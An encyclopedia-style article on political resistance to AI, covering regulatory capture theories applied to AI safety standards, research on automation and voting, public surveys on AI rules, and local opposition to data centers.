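# Political Resistance to AI Deployment and Industry Influence on AI Safety Standards

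## Restriction, safety standards and regulatory capture

Political resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by workers, residents, voters and their representatives to stop, delay or limit the building and use of AI systems. Most of these people fear a specific harm, such as losing a job, paying more for electricity after a data center joins the local grid, or being hurt in an accident. They take their demands to legislatures, regulators, town councils and employers. In the United States, state legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in one year, according to R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington.

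The final rule may differ considerably from the one people first asked for. Lawmakers, officials and technical committees write the rules, and the largest AI companies take part as lobbyists, witnesses and committee members. These companies know more about the systems than almost anyone else and have a lot of money at stake. Conclusions about whether they get the rules they want, and whether the public is worse off when they do, depend on the kind of rule and the standard of proof.

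### Rules that stop and rules that set conditions

A restriction is any rule, contract term or vote that stops, delays or limits the building or use of AI systems. For example, a county board may refuse a permit for a data center, or a union may win a contract clause against replacing staff with software. A safety standard is a requirement or test, set out in law, a code or a technical document, that an AI system or its developer must meet, and a developer that meets it may go ahead.

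The difference between a restriction and a safety standard matters most to people who fear for their work. A translation system may pass every safety test and still leave translators without commissions, because the tests check for dangerous behavior and not for displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to a machine. People who demand a restriction can therefore end up with a safety standard that does little for them. In practice, a standard that a large developer meets easily can work as a ban on a small one, if complying costs more than the small developer can hope to earn.

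Some standards are voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) points out that governing sometimes means banning things but very often means creating incentives, through penalties such as fines and liability or rewards such as legal protection and easier market access. He proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing the systems.

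Safety requirements reach companies through several interdependent kinds of text. A statute creates the legal duty, usually in general terms such as "reasonable care" or "appropriate measures". Where the statute gives an agency the power, the agency writes binding rules that add detail. A code of practice describes how companies can show that they meet the duty. Signing is normally voluntary, but a company that declines must satisfy the regulator some other way. Technical standards specify tests, measurements and paperwork, and the private bodies that write them draw many of their experts from industry.

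The European Union formally links these layers through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements behind it (a "presumption of conformity"). A committee of engineers can thus settle, for most practical purposes, what a statute demands. In the United States, the layers also run between levels of government, since federal law can override state law (preemption). A company that loses the argument over a statute can therefore try again in a standards committee or at another level of government.

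### What counts as capture

Companies that benefit from this process are often accused of regulatory capture, a term people use loosely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law caused by legislators' own carelessness is not capture, nor is a good law that a company successfully lobbied for.

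Wei and colleagues list several harmful outcomes. Rules may be too weak or may shut out newcomers. An agency may enforce a sound rule against only some companies, or may lack the money to enforce it at all. A poor federal law may displace better state laws. They also count influence over "private regulators", such as auditors and standards bodies, as a route to capture if those bodies then shape policy. They regard some industry participation as unavoidable and even desirable, since regulators need the companies' technical knowledge. The experts they interviewed worried chiefly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation.

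In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a higher bar for claims of capture. They ask anyone who alleges it to define the public interest precisely enough for others to refute the definition, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that an industry wanted a policy or benefited from it is not enough to meet this test.

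Evidence of regulatory capture can easily fall short of proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it created would in time adopt the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to be captured, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that it was.

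### Why a company might want to be regulated

Much of the theory goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for money, but new firms will enter to share the subsidy unless the industry can also control entry. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

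Stigler's main test concerned state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want them low. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. All three patterns were statistically significant for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the link with road quality was too weak to rely on, although Stigler reported all three variables as significant. A correlation between limits and interests also does not show who asked for the limits.

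That gap is central to the dispute over Stigler. He held that analysts should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reply that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. A reviewer in ProMarket, an outlet of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article.

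An invented example shows when his mechanism can still be right. Suppose one AI developer, the incumbent, earns 100 while it has a market to itself. If a smaller company enters, the incumbent earns 70 and the entrant earns 15. A legislature then considers a safety rule that would cost each company the same amount. The smaller company will enter only if the rule costs it less than 15.

| Rule | What the entrant does | Incumbent's profit |
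|---|---|---|
| No rule | Enters, earns 15 | 70 |
| Cost of 10 for each company | Enters, earns 5 | 60 |
| Cost of 20 for each company | Stays out | 80 |
| Cost of 35 for each company | Stays out | 65 |
| Cost of 20, entrant exempt | Enters, earns 15 | 50 |

If the cost *c* is below 15, the entrant comes in anyway and the incumbent earns 70 − *c*, less than the 70 it earns without the rule. If *c* is 15 or more, the entrant stays out (at exactly 15 it would earn nothing) and the incumbent earns 100 − *c*, which is more than 70 only if *c* is below 30. The incumbent therefore gains from the rule only when the cost is at least 15 but less than 30. If the law exempts the entrant, the incumbent earns 70 − *c* whatever the cost, so it never gains.

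Within the range, the incumbent gains 30 − *c*, so it gains most when the cost is lowest. A company that wants to keep rivals out will therefore prefer a rule just costly enough to do so, and will try to reduce a cost of 25 toward 15. This means a company that lobbies to soften a strict bill may still want the barrier.

The range exists only because the entrant's expected profit (15) is smaller than the damage it would do to the incumbent (30). If the entrant expected to earn 35, any cost high enough to keep it out would hurt the incumbent more than the competition would.

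Unequal compliance costs widen the range. If compliance costs the incumbent 5 and the entrant 20, the incumbent ends up with 95.

A company's support for a law also depends on what it expects to happen without that law. An incumbent that expects a rule costing it 30 and leaving it with 40 will back a rule that costs it 10 and leaves it with 60, if both rules exempt small companies. R Street lists getting ahead of harsher legislation among AI companies' motives. A large developer may therefore publicly endorse a safety law because the law blocks rivals, because it is milder than the alternative, or because the company's managers think it is a good law, and the endorsement alone does not show which.

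The effect of a rule depends heavily on its exemptions, and Stigler's evidence suggests that small firms often win them. He thought that the political process gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the American government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Several AI laws and bills have exempted smaller developers by applying only to those whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation, while others use a revenue threshold. Ball objects that ordinary developers will soon train models as large as today's biggest, so a fixed compute threshold meant for a few giants will come to cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply.

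### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that openly asked for protection from its competitors would get little sympathy, but *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how it can get that protection without asking. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, took the title from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds and make the public argument for them. Bootleggers support them because their legal competitors close for the day, and, as Yandle later put it, they "grease the political machinery" with part of what they expect to earn.

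The two groups want different details in a regulation. Bootleggers, for example, would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays. Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* gives the 1977 Clean Air Act as his best illustration. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the East were delighted, as were most environmental groups. The miners of cleaner western coal lost their advantage, and electricity customers bore the cost. Yandle's telltale signs of such an alliance are rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms.

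R Street applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, who are mostly sincere, and incumbent developers as the bootleggers, who face fierce competition and would like the state to reduce it. The argument is coherent, but R Street opposes most such regulation and prefers private governance, and its evidence shows that incumbents have a motive to seek protection more than it shows that they have sought it. R Street also reports that the lead in frontier AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Strong rivals give an incumbent more reason to want a regulatory barrier, but they are also the rivals most able to afford compliance.

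Workers can be bootleggers too. Yandle wrote that both industry and labor want protection from competition, from technological change and from losses that threaten profits and jobs. Carpenter and Moss also accept that unions or activists can bend a rule toward their own interests. A union that demands human supervision of an AI system may be right about the danger and may also be protecting its members' jobs. Under the theory, that second motive is no reason to dismiss the safety argument, which still has to be checked on its merits.

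### Capture that weakens the rules

Stigler describes incumbents that seek more regulation. When they obtain costly rules that keep competitors out, the result may be called entry-restricting capture. Carpenter and Moss describe the opposite case, corrosive capture, in which organized firms seek less regulation and make rules less strict, or enforcement less vigorous, than the public interest or the legislature's intent would recommend. Preemption is one tool of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised, and no equally strict federal rule replaced those laws.

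In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that corrosive capture is probably now much more common than efforts to build entry barriers. This is partly because a whole industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier divides it into winners and losers. The worked example also supports their view. A law that exempts small companies cannot protect the incumbent from them, but every unit of cost that lobbyists remove adds directly to the incumbent's profit.

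Carpenter and Moss consider it more suspect when an agency weakens regulation than when elected legislators do, because voters can pass judgment on legislators. Much of the fight over AI rules takes place in legislatures, and by this reasoning a watered-down bill is weaker evidence of capture than an agency's quiet failure to enforce an existing law.

Proof of capture does not settle what to do with a rule. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule's benefits, minus its ordinary costs and the loss that capture adds, still meet the minimum net benefit that makes the policy worth having. They call it strong if the net benefit falls below that minimum. If a rule prevents harm worth 60 and costs 20 to follow, and any positive net benefit is enough, capture can destroy value up to 40 before the public would be better off without the rule. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

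The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any law that singles out a new technology, because the benefits are concentrated among them while the burden on everyone else is spread thinly. He would rather govern AI mostly through general injury, contract and criminal law. Whether he is right depends on the size of *C*, which has to be judged from the evidence in each case.

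### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

A rule can favor large companies without any lobbying. Approval requirements for new drugs and the American banking reforms of 2010 imposed high fixed costs, which large firms can bear more easily. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point even about rules that may do good on balance, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

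The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives researchers a way to measure how regulation affects market concentration. Websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host content, and many of these vendors handle personal data. When enforcement began in May 2018, each such vendor became a legal risk to the site. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. Within a week, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU, and the vendor market became more concentrated. An earlier working paper by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) put the increase in concentration at 17%, from a very low base. The measure rose from 146 to 171 on a scale that adds up the squares of all vendors' percentage market shares, so a single vendor with the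 whole market would score 10,000.

Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from Google's and Facebook's growing relative shares. It happened because websites kept the large vendors when choosing which to drop, not because of visitors' answers to consent requests. In the worked example, a fixed cost stops a company from entering, whereas here small vendors lost existing customers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* reports that the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, though not among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

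Other evidence is mixed. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), repeats the 17% figure and cites research from 2022 in which the largest technology companies gained share in advertising and analytics while smaller firms lost ground. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) finds small websites more vulnerable to losing visitors, although the effect does not change steadily with size. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) finds no large change in the spread of trackers across apps in the UK Google Play store, where Google and Facebook dominated tracking both before and after the GDPR.

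A broad compliance duty can therefore shift market share to the largest firms, at least for some months and in the parts of the market that regulators watch. This should not be called capture, because the share that Google and Facebook gained after the law took effect is not evidence that they had sought it. The privacy protection may also have been worth the increase in market concentration.

### Five questions for each case

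Analysts can apply Carpenter and Moss's tests to any AI rule, with Yandle's coalition in mind, by asking five questions.

1. Who demanded the rule, and why?
2. What did the companies ask for?
3. How did the text change between the first demand and the final version?
4. Who bears the cost?
5. Does a public-interest reason explain the change?

One way to assess regulatory capture is to ask first whether a policy's supporters fear a harm or expect a profit, where the two can be told apart. Companies' letters, testimony and proposed amendments show what they asked for and are the nearest thing to evidence of intent, but a company may praise a bill in public while its trade association works against it. Successive drafts show whether the policy changed, and in whose favor. If a company asked for a provision to be deleted and it was, influence is plausible, though other groups may have asked for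 the same thing.

As the worked example shows, a cost burden that falls on small newcomers is consistent with entry-restricting capture. If the law exempts them and the burden on incumbents shrinks from draft to draft, it is more reasonable to suspect corrosive capture.

The question about public-interest reasons is the hardest, and it is where accusations of capture most often fail. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which historians long took for a favor to the existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal, since it kept costs down and reception good. An AI company that asks legislators to drop a test may likewise be avoiding a burden, or it may know that the test does not work. Wei and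 colleagues sometimes doubt the sincerity of the accusers, because companies themselves allege capture when a rule they dislike would suit a competitor.

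## Job loss and political attitudes

Many people who want limits on AI expect it to take their jobs. Research on earlier automation only partly supports the expectation that displaced workers will ask the state to restrict the technology that replaced them. English farm laborers attacked threshing machines in 1830, but voters exposed to industrial robots in recent decades moved toward politicians who campaigned against imports and immigration. This evidence applies to AI only if displacement by software resembles displacement by machinery.

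### Earlier automation: threshing machines

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, once gave English farm laborers up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, which spread to 45 counties. The rioters burned and looted farms, and they attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

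*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines how much threshing machines contributed to England's Swing riots of 1830–32. It uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to trace the machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with at least one. This gap does not prove that machines caused riots, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. Farmers who feared unrest may also have put off buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect.

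Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to estimate how threshing machines affected riots. Wheat was the only crop worth threshing by machine at the time, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy clay therefore had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the laborers' mood. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, the two economists estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots in a parish between 1830 and 1832. A simple comparison of parishes gives about 0.4.

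The study's main weakness is its incomplete count of machines. Rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them (11%). If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. Clay soils were not linked to earlier unrest or to spending on poor relief, which supports this assumption, but the poor harvest before the riots could have hurt wheat-growing parishes for reasons unrelated to machines.

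The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because laborers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Both results are correlations, which Caprettini and Voth treat as suggestive. The results fit twentieth-century America, where most workers could move into better-paid jobs, and telephone operators and dockworkers lost jobs to automation without comparable unrest.

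The British government answered the riots with soldiers, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper by Caprettini and Voth, reported that technology adoption and patenting lagged for decades in the areas that had seen riots. The published article does not repeat this finding, so it is weak evidence that violent protest succeeded in restricting the technology.

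### Earlier automation: industrial robots

Most of the Swing rioters could not vote. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compares the spread of industrial robots with the swing to Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election to see how displaced workers vote when they can. It estimates each local labor market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationally between 2011 and 2015. It measures the swing as the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

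One additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of 2.0 percentage points. The estimate fell to 0.5 points after the economists controlled for demographics, industry, trade, offshoring and differences between states. It rose to 1.3 points when they used as an instrument each area's 1980 industry mix, which the local economy of the 2010s could not have influenced. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than one at the 25th, so the estimates of 0.5 and 1.3 imply an extra gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points for Trump. His average gain over the previous Republican candidate was 5.9 points, so robots explain a modest part of it.

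Modest effects can still decide a close election. Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points. Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. Her margin in Pennsylvania would have been 0.01 points, and with 75% less growth Trump would have kept that state and the presidency. The calculation also relies on the larger estimate of 1.3. With the estimate of 0.5, Clinton would have won only Michigan of the three.

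A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, gave no usable estimate once all the controls were included. The larger problem is that the study compares places, so it cannot show that the workers who lost out to robots were the ones who switched to Trump. Their neighbors might have switched instead.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used individual survey responses from 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a former welder who now drives a van looks safe from them. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held in the labor market as it was before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting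 robots.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This effect is large, since average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. It remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. The main weakness is that they predicted exposure from background characteristics and did not observe anyone losing a job to a robot. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers describe automation as one of several processes behind the shift toward the radical right.

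Exposure also seems to lower trust in politics. In a 2019 working paper that preceded the study, Anelli and his co-authors found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

### Why voters blame trade and immigration

Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration, and some also campaign against foreign competition, so a vote for one is not a demand to restrict robots. Restricting immigration or trade gives little help to a worker who loses a job to a machine.

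*Misattributed blame*, which uses the 2016 American National Election Studies survey, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little to help them. Workers at greater risk of automation felt less secure in their jobs and were more hostile to trade and immigrants. This correlation is also consistent with workers understanding the cause but seeing no party that offers to limit automation.

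Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) present a theoretical model of why politicians might avoid proposing limits on automation. In the model, economic nationalists care about both factory jobs and national self-sufficiency. Tariffs serve both goals. Limits on robots protect jobs but reduce self-sufficiency, because domestic machines help the country produce more at home. Politicians can therefore unite nationalist voters by opposing imports but would divide them by opposing machines. The model explains how voters who know why they lost their jobs may still rally around tariffs, though it cannot show how many voters reason this way.

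Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions also helped turn economic distress into support for the right. At the time of the study, he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test this.

Accurate information about the cause of job losses does not seem to change people's policy views. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, gave respondents information about automation and then asked about policy. In all three, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that the information also did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for technological change.

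Zhang's results are evidence against the idea that voters blame foreigners only because they haven't been told about automation. The main weakness is that participants read a short text, which is very different from losing a job. The results also bear only indirectly on limits on automation, since the main findings concern globalization and preparing workers.

### What worried workers want

Studies disagree about what workers who fear automation want from the state. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that, in a representative sample of almost 4,300 American workers, fear of losing a job to robots or AI was associated with populist attitudes and support for higher taxes and government handouts. Telling workers the risk of job loss in their own occupation changed the levels of taxes and handouts they preferred. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023),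 the economists' own summary reposted on Naked Capitalism, adds that workers planned to protect their jobs by joining a union rather than by learning new skills or changing occupation. The study did not follow the workers to see how many joined.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes compensation, such as payments to people who lose their jobs, from "protectionist" policies that slow the technology down. Most people in the study thought well of new technology at work, and few wanted to slow it. Those who worried about technology did want the government to slow it, and this held in both the correlations and an experiment. Unlike Golin and Rauh, the study found little evidence that worry increased demand for compensation.

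The two studies asked different people different questions, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a worried minority, not workers in general, wants to restrict a technology. The correlations don't establish that worry causes this wish, because people who dislike new technology for other reasons may both report more worry and want it slowed.

Zhang and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, more recently asked similar questions about AI in a survey of 2,440 American adults. They told participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, except for a control group, which received no forecast (UC Merced, 2025). Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their views on when the losses would come or their support for government responses such as retraining,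 according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Menon and Zhang's survey experiment is the closest thing to a repeat of Zhang's 2019 experiments for AI, and its results largely agree with them. It is already dated, because the survey ran in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, and the earliest forecast date in the experiment has since arrived. A forecast may also affect people's attitudes less than seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

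Using AI may even weaken support for limiting it. In a British experiment, *Rage Against the Machine*, people who received help from a generative AI system did not feel more at risk afterwards. They saw more benefits for themselves and society, were less inclined to support limits on its use, and became more favorable to progressive social policy. The experiment measured first reactions to a helpful tool, and an employee whose manager uses the same tool to cut staff may feel differently.

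Beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI seem to matter more to political attitudes than general warnings do. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and grouped them by what they thought AI would do to companies, consumers and workers. A significant share saw AI as a threat that would replace workers' skills and harm consumers. They preferred policies that delay job loss over those that help workers adapt. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines. The survey shows only an association, and partisans may have taken their view of AI from their party.

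*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* finds that politicians mostly expect AI to complement workers and favor long-term measures, while citizens more often expect it to replace workers and want protection from immediate harm. Politicians were more skeptical of the economic benefits in communities where earlier automation had spread widely. Legislators may therefore resist demands for limits on AI because they expect workers to gain, even if no company has lobbied them.

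### Who should write the rules, and for what purpose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about the design of AI rules. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random.

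Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm from AI or to promote innovation. Either government authorities or technology companies would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time. The preference for government over companies was about a quarter as large, with the government proposal winning roughly 53% of the time when the pair differed on this point. The results also varied by country.

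| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
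| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

In the workplace, the area most closely related to job loss, respondents had no clear preference about whether government or companies should write the rules. Their preference for safety was as strong there as in policing and warfare. Companies that help write safety standards may therefore meet less public objection than the word "capture" suggests, at least until the rules prove weak.

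People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Older, better-educated and richer people supported regulation more, but occupation had no significant association with support, so concern about AI does not seem to be concentrated among workers in particular jobs. Political ideology also made no difference to support, although Borwein and colleagues found a partisan divide. Borwein and colleagues asked about specific policies on job loss, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and people of different parties can agree that it does.

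Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which stresses innovation and leaves much to the market, is furthest from public preferences, including those of Americans. Their evidence is much stronger on safety than on who should write the rules. Their survey leaves out much of what lawmakers argue about, including costs, penalties and exemptions for small companies. They also acknowledge that a single survey cannot track how attitudes change.

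For people who fear for their jobs, the experiment's most important gap is the ambiguity of the word "safety". Respondents chose between rules against "AI harms" and rules for innovation, and some may have counted job loss as a harm while others did not. No proposal would have banned a use of AI or slowed its introduction, so a majority for safety in this experiment does not show majority support for restricting AI.

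### Concern, support and votes

In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 American adults, cited by Frey and colleagues, 72% feared a future in which computers and robots could do more human jobs. A majority (58%) said there should be a cap on the number of jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, while 41% disagreed. Restricting machines to hazardous jobs had 85% support. Polls can find this kind of widespread concern and majority support for limits even when hardly anyone votes on the issue.

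These answers are weak evidence of how people will vote. Suppose 58 of every 100 voters favor a cap on job replacement and 41 oppose it, but only five voters on each side care enough to change their vote over it. A candidate who backs the cap gains five votes and loses five, even though the cap has a 17-point lead. If the opponents include employers who also finance campaigns, the candidate may be better off staying silent.

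Magistro and Lee-Whiting ran experiments in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in which they told people about the costs and benefits of automation. The information had little effect on people's policy preferences, but it did affect whether they thought a company had acted fairly in automating. Magistro and Lee-Whiting suggest that this could make automation more politically important. An obviously unfair round of layoffs might therefore change how people vote even if forecasts of job losses do not, though the experiments did not measure voting.

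Free Systems' 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash to AI has not yet begun. It cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Amodei has a stake in AI, and the studies of earlier automation do not show that losses on this scale will come. If they do, Caprettini and Voth's findings suggest that the reaction will be strongest where the losses are rapid and geographically concentrated and workers have no other jobs to move to.

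Job losses from AI may also be hard to organize against, because the affected workers are spread across many employers and may never learn why a company stopped hiring. Opponents of a proposed data center, by contrast, know the company and the site, and can often take their objections to a local board.

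## Opposition to data centers

A data center is a building that houses computers that store and process data, along with their power and cooling equipment. AI developers train and run their systems in very large ones, which can use as much electricity as a small city. In little more than a year, opposition to these buildings grew from complaints at zoning hearings into a national election issue. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents have won many limits on where companies build and how much power they use, but very little that would make AI systems safer.

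### How a project raises local costs

Applied Digital, a Texas company, is building a $3 billion data center campus called Polaris Forge 2 on the edge of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. The campus will use 280 megawatts, according to Fortune reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). Running at full power for a year, it would use as much electricity as about 230,000 homes, assuming 10,500 kilowatt-hours per home. Residents worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic and electricity bills, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026).

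North Dakota exempts the servers, computers and cooling systems in the $3 billion Harwood data center from its 5% sales tax. If $2 billion were spent on exempt equipment, the state would forgo $100 million. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, expects the project to bring the town $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 per resident. Because the state bears the cost of the exemption, the project can be a good deal for Harwood even if it is a poor one for North Dakota.

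The effect on electricity bills depends on who pays for new power lines and generating plants. State utility commissions normally let utilities recover their costs from customers through rates. Suppose a hypothetical utility serves 500,000 households and its grid costs $600 million a year. Households use half of the electricity and pay half of the cost, or $600 each per year. A data center that raised total electricity use by 20% would cut the households' share from 50% to 41.7%.

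| Case | Yearly grid cost shared by all customers | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $600 million | $600 |
| Data center, $60 million of upgrades | $660 million | $550 |
| Data center, $240 million of upgrades | $840 million | $700 |
| $240 million of upgrades, but the data center never opens | $840 million | $840 |
| Data center pays for its own $240 million of upgrades | $600 million | $600 |

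In the last case, the data center pays only for its upgrades. When everyone shares the cost, households lose if the data center raises grid costs by a larger percentage than electricity use. In this example, they break even at $120 million of upgrades. Households lose most if the utility builds for a customer that never arrives, which is why some opponents want developers to provide financial guarantees. The example leaves out the price of electricity, which can also rise when demand grows faster than supply.

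Cost is a major reason for opposition to data centers in Ohio. Isabel Nissley, an environment reporter interviewed in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), said that demand from data centers was driving up energy costs across the state and that residents were worried about what they would have to cut from their budgets next.

### Zoning boards, moratoriums and utility commissions

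Large projects often need a council or zoning board to change the permitted use of the land. Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry in September 2025, about three weeks after residents heard of the project, and construction began the same month. The developer Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center in Clarksville, Arkansas. Debra Hobbs, a former state legislator who opposed the city's incentives for it, said many residents did not know about the project until construction began, despite several public meetings, according to WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Truthout (2026) reports that some companies also made local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, a practice that Google and others now say they will end.

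Residents who lose a zoning vote can sometimes force a referendum, but the rules give officials and developers many ways to challenge it. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several disputes from the spring. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive for a data center. Opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, however, submitted 21,029 valid signatures, more than the 15,611 they needed.

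A town or county can also impose a moratorium, a temporary ban that gives it time to study the effects or write new rules. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums by election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions nationwide had approved moratoriums or bans by then. In California's San Gabriel Valley, Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park adopted moratoriums (Governing, 2026).

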